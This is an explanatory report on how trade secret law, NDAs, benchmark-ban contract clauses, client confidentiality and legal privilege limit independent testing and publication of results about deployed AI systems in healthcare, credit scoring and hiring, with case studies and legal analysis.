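# Confidentiality Agreements as Obstacles to Independent Evaluation of Deployed AI

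## What an independent evaluator needs and why companies withhold it

Independent evaluation of an AI system means testing or review by people who neither built it nor answer to those who sell or use it. Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies now use many AI systems on real cases, often ones bought from another company. Much of what an evaluator would need to see is confidential. The reason may be trade secret law, a duty to keep a client's or patient's affairs private, or a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which someone who receives information promises not to reveal it. All three can apply in one project.

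Suppose an analyst at an American hospital has compared a year of alerts from a purchased model, which warns which inpatients are about to deteriorate, with what happened to the patients. She now has an error rate that other hospitals would want to know, but her hospital's contract has a confidentiality clause, and she cannot tell whether it lets her publish. The *Communications* section of the Code of Federal Regulations bars developers of certified health-records software from restricting what users communicate about their experiences with it. However, developers may restrict communications that disclose "non-user-facing aspects" of the software and, within limits, their intellectual property. The rule does not mention error rates. It covers only certified products, as ONC's official guide, *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), explains, so she loses even this protection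 if the model came from a separate company and is not part of the certified software.

The analyst is invented, but many hospitals probably have figures like hers. In a survey by ASTP/ONC, the US health department's office for health technology, 71 percent of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80 percent used models from their records system vendor, and 82 percent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. Her uncertainty also has precedents. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, a 2018 article that predates the federal rule, quotes a hospital's chief medical informatics officer whose vendor asked to approve all screenshots before publication. The officer could not share the document setting out this policy.

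### Who holds what

A deployed system involves the developer that builds and supplies it, the deployer that uses it on real cases, and the person whose treatment, loan or claim depends on the result. Each typically holds different pieces of the evidence.

| | Model | Input data | Outcomes | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameters, code, version history | Training and test data; live inputs if the system runs on its servers | Results of its own tests | Design records, test reports, known faults |
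| Deployer | Often only an interface | Records of its own patients, applicants or customers | What later happened to many of those people | The contract, local test results, incident logs |
| Person affected | Nothing | Part of their own record | Their own result | Perhaps a notice or a letter |

An evaluator measuring an error rate most needs the recorded outcomes, since nobody can count a model's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that a decision system's results are spread across many individuals, so often only the organization making the decisions can evaluate them together. A single person sees one result and has nothing to compare it with. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Facebook job advertisements that employers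 could show only to men. A lawyer in that dispute explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

The organization using an AI system tends to have the best evidence about it in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that access to this evidence therefore strengthens an evaluation but also raises doubts about its independence. The hospital analyst, for example, works for a deployer, so her study is not strictly independent, but an outsider could hardly repeat it without her hospital's records.

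Deployers in turn depend on developers for documents. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, developers had to give detailed "source attribute" information about predictive tools supplied as part of certified health software. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a proposed rule that would remove this "model card" requirement. In Britain, National Health Service procurement rules ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness but do not require full disclosure of proprietary datasets or training procedures, and *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* concludes that health organizations there rely largely on manufacturers' own evidence. Developers may also lack information themselves. Vendors interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI sold to American governments, build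 on other companies' models and can pass on only what those suppliers reveal.

### Kinds of access

Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. It can show whether a lending model treats two applicants differently when only their sex differs. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says in the report section *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to assess unlawful discrimination. Black-box access cannot show what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, because a thief could retrain it and remove its safeguards.

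White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and run a model's internal parameters and code. One organization that commented to NTIA argued that auditors need this level of access. But an evaluator cannot tell from the parameters whether nurses act on a model's alerts or have learned to ignore them.

With access to documents and staff, an evaluator can read design records and test reports and interview the people who made the choices. This can establish what the developer trained the model to predict and on whose records, but not that the version running today behaves as the documents describe. An evaluator therefore has to start from the claim being tested and ask for the access needed to test it. The data a deployer already collects may be unsuitable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* warns that a monitoring statistic can be good at catching failures but useless for ranking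 two systems.

### What a trade secret is, and what contracts add

The US definition of a trade secret dates from 1996, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended it in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including methods, formulas and program code. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, divides the definition into three elements, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has a close counterpart to each.

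To count as secret in the US, information must not be generally known to others who could profit from it, or readily ascertainable by them through proper means. In the EU, it must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. The EU text also covers the precise configuration of components, so a new combination of familiar techniques can count as secret.

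The US statute requires information to have independent economic value, actual or potential, that comes from its secrecy. The directive requires it to have commercial value because it is secret. Under the directive's recitals, information has such value if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business interests or ability to compete.

*Protection.* The holder must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. This is a large part of why NDAs are so routine, since a company that shows its model to outsiders without one weakens its trade secret claim.

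The analyst's error rate fits this test badly. It doesn't show a rival how to build the model, and the hospital calculated it from its own patients' records. A vendor could argue that publication would reduce its sales, and the EU recital on harm to business interests gives that argument some support. Cofone and Strandburg think courts should reject such claims because error rates give competitors no usable insight into the underlying invention.

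Trade secret law also allows a good deal of testing. The U.S. Code treats theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means of learning a secret, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from that category. The directive treats independent discovery as lawful. It also allows someone to observe, study, disassemble or test a product they lawfully possess, as long as no valid duty limits their acquiring the secret. A recital allows reverse engineering "except when otherwise contractually agreed", but adds that legislators may limit such agreements.

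An evaluator usually reaches an AI system as a service and has to accept the provider's terms to get an account before testing it. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that six use these terms to restrict benchmarking, one expressly and five through bans on competing uses that could plausibly extend to it.

Cofone and Strandburg add a reason why the freedom to reverse engineer is worth less for decision systems than for ordinary goods. A competitor can buy a machine and take it apart, but a lender keeps its scoring model in-house. The model's decisions are spread across thousands of applicants, and the lender may be the only one with the data needed to build anything similar. Reverse engineering and independent invention normally end a secret in practice after some years, but they may never do so for decision systems, even where the secret cost little to create.

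The directive makes an exception for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, and it leaves in place rules that require companies to give information to authorities. The exception for disclosures protects a person who already has the information but gives an outside evaluator no right to obtain it.

Secrecy, whatever its legal basis, can act on an evaluation at four points:

- Getting in. The developer or deployer may refuse access, or grant it only to people who sign its terms.
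- What may be examined. An evaluator may get an interface but no parameters, or test reports but no interviews with staff.
- What evidence may be kept. Terms may require the evaluator to return or destroy logs and documents, after which nobody can recheck the work.
- What may be published. The company may hold a right to edit, delay or stop the report.

The hospital analyst has passed the first three, at least for the question she asked, and is stuck at the last.

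### The case for secrecy

The economic argument for secrecy is that a company that spends years on a model and then has to reveal how it works may see a rival sell the same thing without having paid for the research. Patents and copyright cover only part of what is valuable, and according to the directive's recitals, small and medium-sized firms rely on trade secrets even more than large ones. Once information is published, no court order can make it secret again. The recitals also state that enforceable secrecy helps firms and research institutions share knowledge with each other, because the recipient is bound. By the same logic, a developer that could not hold an evaluator to an NDA might well show the evaluator nothing.

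Vendors do fear competitors, whether or not that fear is justified in a given case. One vendor interviewed in *Disclosure or Marketing?* assumed that anything given to a government agency would become public through records requests. Another said it would not want to put its methods on a disclosure form.

Another reason for secrecy is that people can game a system once they know how it works. If tax authorities published the rules that select returns for audit, cheats would write returns that avoid triggering them. Uber drivers used online forums to work out and exploit the company's dispatch system, and Uber kept changing the system in response. Evaluators have the same reason to keep their tests secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that a developer who knows the test questions or the scoring method can raise the score without improving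 the quality the test is meant to measure, and that test items can accidentally end up in training data.

Access also creates security risks because, as NTIA notes, it can expose the developer's trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse of a system. Privacy is another concern. To test a lending model for discrimination, an evaluator may need the personal records of applicants who never agreed to take part. Evaluating medical AI involves both kinds of confidentiality, since the vendor wants to protect its model and the hospital its patients' privacy. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) describes the result as a "low trust" environment, in which even anonymized data can be shared only after privacy contracts and ethics clearances, which slow testing.

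### Secrecy as cover for poor performance

Cofone and Strandburg accept that some of these concerns are sound and ask who gets to judge them. Their answer draws on principal-agent economics, in which an agent acts on someone else's behalf but knows more than that person and has its own interests. They treat organizations that make decisions about jobs, credit, housing or liberty as agents of the public. They include private firms because laws against discrimination and unfair dealing already oblige those firms to serve public ends. Even without bad faith, such an agent can save money by tolerating errors that harm other people, then cite trade secrets or the risk of gaming to avoid disclosing those errors.

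They give the example of PredPol, a predictive policing program, and cite findings that 99.4 to 99.9 percent of its predictions were false positives, depending on the type of crime. They argue that a police department will complain to the vendor about a crime the program missed, while the people it wrongly flagged have no say.

The economic case for secrecy is that exclusive profits encourage useful invention, but they do so only if buyers can tell good products from bad. Decision systems are often what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. In those cases, secrecy may make a poor model as profitable as a good one. The claim to secrecy should therefore be stronger for an accurate system, which probably took real investment, than for an inaccurate one, which has little worth copying. When a government commissions custom software, the contract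 price already covers the cost of development, so the developer does not need secrecy to recover it.

Gaming is also possible only under certain conditions. People must be able to change something the system measures, in a way that raises their score without making them more eligible, and the change must be worth the effort or expense. Nobody can game their own age or a model's choice of training data. An applicant who learns that a lender weighs missed payments and then pays on time isn't gaming the system, because the lender wants applicants to pay on time.

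Cofone and Strandburg propose that companies first disclose error rates, broken down by type of error and by social group, because these rates don't reveal the system's method or help anyone cheat it. The breakdown is essential because an overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In their example, a system that is wrong in 10 percent of all cases may be 97 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent accurate for another, which is possible if the first group makes up about 78 percent of the cases. Such a gap would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, and the company would have to justify the pattern or reveal more.

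The proposal has weaknesses. The right answer is often unknown in the cases that matter. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample more closely or checking past decisions later, and concede that the results will be approximate. Vendors also fairly object that single-site figures depend on the local patients and the alert threshold the hospital chose, which is a reason to publish the method alongside the figures. Finally, an incentive to hide faults does not prove that any particular company is hiding one.

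The argument from incentives mainly addresses concerns about trade secrets and gaming. It is much less relevant to security and privacy, since a model's inaccuracy doesn't justify exposing patients' records, and thieves can misuse even a mediocre model. For those risks, NTIA looks to vetting researchers before they see sensitive components, and to monitoring and limiting their access.

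## Contract terms that forbid testing or publishing

Vendors usually combine a confidentiality clause like the one in the hospital analyst's contract with other common terms. Each term applies at one or more of the four points where secrecy can affect an evaluation. The wording below is typical and does not come from any single contract.

| Clause | Typical wording | What it stops | Where it acts |
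|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of confidential information | All non-public information about the product, marked or not | Sharing anything the definition covers, trade secret or otherwise | What may be published |
| Permitted purpose | Use solely for internal business purposes | Research, and tests for anyone else's benefit | What may be examined |
| Reverse engineering ban | Shall not attempt to discover how the model works | Probing the model to find its rules or inputs | What may be examined |
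| Benchmark ban | Shall not disclose the results of any benchmark test | Publishing performance figures | What may be published |
| Publication approval | No publication without prior written consent | Any report the vendor dislikes | What may be published |
| Return or destruction | Return or destroy all materials when the contract ends | Rechecking the work later | What evidence may be kept |
| Non-disparagement | Make no statement that harms the vendor's reputation | Criticism, even if it reveals no secret | What may be published |
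| Injunction or damages | A breach causes irreparable harm | Nothing directly, but it raises the cost of breaking the other terms | All four, mainly publication |

Customers often have to accept such terms before they can use an AI system. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found that cities had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use AI systems behind vendor paywalls. A city therefore agrees to any limits the contract places on publishing before it can find out how well the system works.

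### One vendor's terms in detail

American lenders use FICO scores to predict who will repay. The scores come from models owned by Fair Isaac. Resellers pass Fair Isaac's terms on to their customers, and one such form, FinThrive's *Fair Isaac Scores*, contains several of the clauses in the table.

The form allows some testing. A customer can obtain archived scores, stripped of consumers' identities, to check how well they predicted repayment on its own accounts and to compare them internally with other scores. It may do this only for a single project and its own benefit. It may not use the scores for other validation, for benchmarking, or for "any other purpose that may result in the replacement" of the scores. The form therefore rules out a test meant to help other lenders choose between scores.

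Even after a permitted test, the customer may not disclose "the results of any validations" to a third party unless the law clearly requires it, Fair Isaac consents in writing beforehand, or the recipient is the customer's own agent. The clause is both a benchmark ban and a publication approval requirement. Agility Credit's *Terms Applicable to FICO* has almost the same sentence for scores delivered by Equifax, a large credit bureau, so the restriction isn't specific to one reseller.

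The customer may use each score only once and may store scores solely for regulatory compliance, which makes results hard to recheck later. Fair Isaac can audit the customer's records and systems on site, but the customer gets no matching right to inspect the model. Fair Isaac and the reseller cap their combined liability at $10,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Neither side ordinarily owes the other for lost profits, but a customer that uses or discloses scores in breach of the terms loses that protection.

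Definitions of confidential information can be broader still. *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Hrdy and Seaman, 2024) describes a case in which a federal appeals court enforced an agreement that covered whatever information the disclosing party considered proprietary or confidential. An error rate is hard to protect as a trade secret, but under a definition like that the vendor may only have to object to its release to keep it confidential.

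Non-disparagement clauses can apply even to public information. An evaluator who has signed one could breach it by repeating a true criticism from a newspaper.

An injunction is the remedy that matters most to an evaluator because a judge can forbid disclosure before any findings are published. American courts require the party seeking one to show irreparable harm, but in many agreements the signer concedes this in advance.

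### The DeWitt clause

The ban on publishing benchmarks comes from database software. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a set of standard tests with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, ran them on several databases and published the results. Oracle's was very slow. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) reports DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him. DeWitt recalled that "everybody soon inserted this clause" banning publication of benchmarks, although IBM still had not done so in 2002.

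The story of the phone call comes from DeWitt's memory of it twenty years later, but the clauses are well documented. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) names Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the vendors that used them.

Vendors have a reason for wanting to hear from testers first. According to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), reviewers who must ask permission will get the latest version of the software and its documentation, so their reviews should be more accurate. An outdated version can spoil a test, but a vendor could deal with that by asking testers to check their version, without taking a veto over the results.

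Some companies have since dropped the ban. *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) announced that Databricks was removing the clause from its terms and called the practice bad for customers and for innovation. Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* reports that Databricks' rival Snowflake followed with a similar change. Databricks had a strong result to advertise at the time, and its new terms require a vendor that publishes tests of Databricks to accept tests of its own product.

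Other contracts still contain the clause. Luu writes in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* that Oracle still forbids benchmarking, and Dicken finds in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors restrict comparative tests. The FICO terms include a similar restriction for credit scoring, and the online terms of several AI providers also restrict benchmarking.

### Binding people who never negotiated

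A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so vendors require the customer to get each new person's agreement too. Under the FICO terms, a bank can share scores with an outside agent only after the agent signs a contract limiting it to the bank's own permitted uses and holding it to the rest of the terms. That contract must also name Fair Isaac as a third-party beneficiary, which would let Fair Isaac sue the agent directly. A university researcher engaged by the bank to check the scores would have to sign such a contract and could not publish the results.

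Employees come under the vendor's terms through their employer. Agility Credit's *FICO Scoring Certifications* forbids the client to let its employees, agents or subcontractors reverse engineer the model, and requires the client to cover any losses that result from breaking its obligations. The client therefore has good reason to write matching duties into its employment agreements, which can bind employees who have never seen the vendor's contract.

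### How common the terms are

Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 confidentiality agreements that parties had disclosed in federal trade secret lawsuits. Of these, 93 percent were between employers and employees. Law students recorded the terms of each agreement, and one of the two professors checked every entry.

Some 97 percent of the agreements protected "confidential" information, while 77 percent expressly protected trade secrets. About 40 percent had no exclusions, even for information that was already public, and 93 percent had no time limit. Under most of these agreements, someone who tested a model and then changed jobs would have to stay silent for life. The employer could seek an injunction under 79 percent of the agreements and recover attorney's fees under 48 percent.

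Agreements that end up in court may differ from those that don't, and the study excluded contracts between businesses. It therefore gives no estimate for contracts between AI developers and deployers.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public records requests in 23 states for essential information about six predictive government programs, choosing widely used ones from companies, nonprofits and academic partnerships. They wanted to know whether an outsider could learn what policy judgments the programs contained and evaluate their usefulness and fairness. In almost every case, the responses did not provide enough information to do so.

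Brauneis and Goodman concluded that overbroad trade secret claims were part of the problem, but a smaller obstacle than the lack of information that governments often had themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* reports that they found agencies consistently lacked basic facts, such as what data a system was trained on or which inputs it used. The agencies could not have released this information even without confidentiality clauses, because they never had it.

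Nobody has a reliable count of AI contracts with these terms, largely because the contracts are often confidential themselves. Researchers mostly see the ones that someone has litigated, posted online or released under a public records law, and those aren't a representative sample. The terms are somewhat better documented in health software contracts because the "gag clauses" there drew federal attention.

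Compliance with these clauses is also hard to observe. An analyst who reads her contract and drops a project leaves no public record, so a count of lawsuits and threats would underestimate how often the clauses stop research. But a hospital or bank may leave a test unpublished simply because nobody had time to write it up, so not every unpublished test should be counted as suppressed.

### Legal limits on the clauses

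The best-known challenge to a benchmark ban is *People v. Network Associates, Inc.*, which a New York trial court decided in January 2003. Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus and firewall software. Its disks and download page carried "rules and regulations" forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without the company's consent. In 1999 the online magazine *Network World Fusion* apparently asked to review the company's firewall, was refused, and published a comparison anyway. The firewall did badly, and the company protested, quoting the clause.

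New York's attorney general sued and won, but on a narrow ground. The license agreement did not contain the ban and stated that it was the entire agreement between the parties. The judge reasoned that customers who read both texts might think the "rules and regulations" came from some outside law, so the wording could deceive them. She prohibited that wording and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting the publication of tests again.

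The ruling protects customers from misleading notices, but it gives little help to a customer who has signed a contract that plainly states the same ban. The company told the court that it had meanwhile adopted a notice asking testers to contact it and verify their version, which would address the concern about accuracy without a ban.

The U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* voids terms in standardized contracts that restrict an individual's review or "performance assessment" of a product, and makes it unlawful to offer such terms. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can enforce the Act.

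The Consumer Review Fairness Act could protect a person who pays for an AI service under fixed terms and posts test results. But the Act covers only individuals who had no meaningful chance to negotiate, and it excludes employment and independent contractor agreements. It also lets contracts forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information. ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, a law firm's guide, concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover contracts between businesses. A hospital or bank that buys a model is therefore unlikely to be protected.

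The Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity, set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, lets individuals disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include it in a sealed court filing. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that fails to do so loses the right to extra damages and attorney's fees under the Act.

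This immunity applies to liability under trade secret law. Its text doesn't mention breach of contract, which is the claim a vendor would more naturally bring against someone for disclosing an error rate.

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company that misled investors about its model's accuracy may have committed such a violation, but a biased or inaccurate model isn't one in itself.

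Neither the trade secret immunity nor Rule 21F-17 protects disclosures to the press or the public. Katyal, who favors whistleblower protection as a check on private algorithms, cites Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Wylie risked liability under his NDAs when he told a newspaper about the harvesting of about 50 million Facebook profiles. His account led to federal inquiries.

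The remaining limit is the public policy defense, which anyone can in principle raise if a vendor or employer sues them under a contract. According to Hrdy and Seaman, courts can refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement if legislation makes it unenforceable or if public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A clear example of an agreement that courts can refuse to enforce is one that would stop an employee from testifying against a former employer.

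Many courts enforce confidentiality agreements as written. In 1975, a federal court in Michigan found that former employees had taken no trade secrets, but it still awarded an injunction and damages because they had broken the agreements.

Hrdy and Seaman would reverse this default and require employers to justify any agreement that covers more than trade secrets. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) also favors narrower enforcement, arguing that other laws already protect the most valuable information. Both focus mainly on workers' freedom to change jobs, so an evaluator would have to persuade a judge to extend the reasoning to test results.

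Massachusetts law may give her more protection, because a 2018 statute can displace contract claims over economically valuable information that is not a trade secret. A state court applied the statute to an NDA in 2021.

### A bank employee with error rates

Suppose an American bank buys a credit score on the FICO terms described above, and one of its employees wants to publish the score's error rates by racial group.

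She first has to calculate the rates. The permitted purpose allows the bank to validate archived scores on its own account data but forbids linking them to information that identifies individual consumers. US lenders generally don't record race outside mortgage lending, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. She could not match those to the archived scores without breaking that term, so she can calculate the rates only if the records already carry a group label. The reverse engineering ban doesn't stop her as long as she compares scores with repayments and doesn't try to work out how the model produces them.

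If she wants an outside statistician to check her method, the bank must appoint that person as its agent, on Fair Isaac's terms. The statistician can help with the bank's internal validation but cannot publish the results.

The ban on disclosing validation results covers publication. No general law clearly requires a bank to publish the results, so the bank would need Fair Isaac's written consent. The employee would probably also need the bank's consent under her employment agreement.

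*Network Associates* doesn't help her, because the ban is in the contract and doesn't mislead anyone about its source. The Consumer Review Fairness Act doesn't help either, because the customer is a bank and the Act excludes her employment agreement. She could raise the public policy defense, but probably only after publishing and being sued, and by then she might have lost her job.

The bank has a warranty that the scoring algorithm does not use any characteristic prohibited by fair lending rules. Her figures could not show a breach, because a model that does not use race can still be less accurate for one racial group than another. The bank's only remedy for a breach would be to have the affected scores recalculated.

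If the figures make her suspect unlawful discrimination, she can take them in confidence to a regulator or a lawyer, with immunity from trade secret claims. If they suggest that the bank misled its investors, she can also go to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 would bar the bank from using her confidentiality agreement to stop her. She would still need written consent from both companies to publish the figures without risking a lawsuit.

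## When the auditor or the deployer owes confidentiality to a client

If the bank in that example hired an outside auditor to check the credit score, the auditor would owe the bank confidentiality, and the bank would still owe it to the borrowers whose records the audit uses. People call both duties client confidentiality, but they protect different parties. The bank can waive the auditor's duty at any time, since it comes mainly from a contract that protects the bank, but it cannot waive its own duty on the borrowers' behalf, which comes largely from privacy law.

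### From engagement letter to report

A commissioned audit starts with an engagement letter, the contract between the auditor and the company that pays. It specifies the system to be audited, the questions to be answered, the fee and what the auditor will deliver. The client commonly owns the report, while the auditor keeps its methods and working papers. Under the usual confidentiality terms, the client also decides who else reads the findings. An auditor who discovers harm reports it to the client. If the client does nothing, the auditor can resign, but publicly explaining why would probably breach the letter. The auditor can still report suspected violations of law to regulators through the protected routes, though no general American law requires an AI auditor to do so.

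The examples here come from hiring because those are the best documented. Hospitals, banks and insurers rarely make their audits public. HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for campus and early-career hires. HireVue chose this use, although ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a "challenging" one. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.

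HireVue's software set aside about 5 percent of videos for human scoring because they had too little content. The audit led to the discovery that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers. HireVue reported that it had closed the gap by letting the algorithm score those answers. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on this and every other fix without checking.

HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a January 2021 press release, quoting the finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." In ORCAA's report, that sentence begins "The assessments," which in context means the ready-made ones. The report also states that it was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms." Alex Engler (2021), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had read a copy and argued in *Fast Company* that HireVue was misrepresenting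 it.

VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that other readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could check for themselves. O'Neil told The Markup, a news site, that she could not comment on the audit. The agreement didn't prevent public criticism, and HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) notes that the report could be downloaded from HireVue's website by April 2022. But while the dispute was in the news, HireVue controlled access to the evidence and the auditor did not comment.

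### How often paid auditors publish

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, identified 438 people at 189 organizations connected with AI auditing, surveyed 152 and interviewed ten. Only 56 of those surveyed had taken part in an audit. The survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several respondents said client confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more.

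Some auditors may have withheld links to their audits because the survey was anonymous and a link would reveal who they were. A better measure of obstruction is the 37 percent (16 of the 43) who said they needed the ability to publish a report but lacked it. Auditors with no contract with the company generally didn't report this problem, and half of them always published, but the survey included only 11 such auditors.

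In The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), O'Neil recalls lawyers telling her that the company would lose "plausible deniability" if she found a problem it couldn't fix. She called this the most common reason she failed to get an auditing job.

### Audits run through lawyers

A company with this fear can put its lawyers in charge of the testing. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, even when an opponent in a lawsuit demands them. If lawyers choose the data, define the comparisons and use the results to advise the company, the privilege may also cover the test.

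A federal court in California accepted this argument in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They asked for the data, code and results of Workday's own bias tests, arguing that privilege protects conversations with lawyers but not facts or engineering work. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request in May 2026. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she distinguished raw data, which is not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it, which can reveal legal thinking. The district judge let the ruling stand in June.

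The protection has limits:

- A lawyer who merely orders the test or receives a copy doesn't make it privileged.
- Testing for ordinary business reasons, or to satisfy a regulator, probably falls outside the privilege. A company can't safely relabel a routine compliance audit after someone complains.
- A company that cites favorable results in court to defend its product may have to hand over the data behind them.

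Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and keep the results from people who say the product harmed them.

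Privilege is defensible because a company that expects its tests to become evidence against it may decide not to test, and a secret test can still lead to a repair. But outsiders can't see whether the repair happened, and 80 percent of the auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had recommended changes that companies did not make. The *Workday* ruling doesn't bind other courts, but both accounts of it come from law firms that advise employers, and both recommend that companies copy Workday's arrangement.

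### New York's attempt to require publication

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the client does not get to decide whether to publish audit results, at least in principle. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects or highly scores people of different races and sexes. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

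Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said the law didn't apply to them. A missing report could therefore mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

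There is some direct evidence that employers suppress audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a clear reason to withhold poor results. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a plaintiff or a federal regulator, and the damages could exceed the city's fines.

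Employers do publish unfavorable figures. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, which came from 44 reports, 53 percent included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits, and one audit contains many ratios.

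Outsiders also can't recheck an audit from a published summary. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all those applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28 percent if those applicants resemble the rest. Only someone with the underlying records could narrow the range. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company that posted the report.

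The city did little to check compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found few problems, while the New York State Comptroller found 17 potential violations in the same group. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but agreed to strengthen its reviews.

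### Why financial auditors can speak

Financial statement auditors are also paid by the company they examine and owe it confidentiality. Yet companies listed on American stock exchanges must file audited accounts, and the auditor must sign a public opinion on whether those accounts are fair in all material respects. The working papers stay private, but the client can't negotiate the opinion's basic form or keep an unfavorable one out of the filing.

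A financial auditor's opinion is useful because it refers to detailed accounting and auditing standards that readers can look up. AI auditing has few such standards, and only 7 percent of auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey used a standardized framework and set of tools. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, made each company's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

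Financial auditors also have duties that override a client's wish for silence. If an auditor finds a probable illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and senior management fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the board of directors. The company must then notify the SEC within one business day. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report. A company that dismisses its auditor must disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts and file a letter from the auditor saying whether it agrees with the company's description. ORCAA had no comparable channel for commenting on HireVue's press release.

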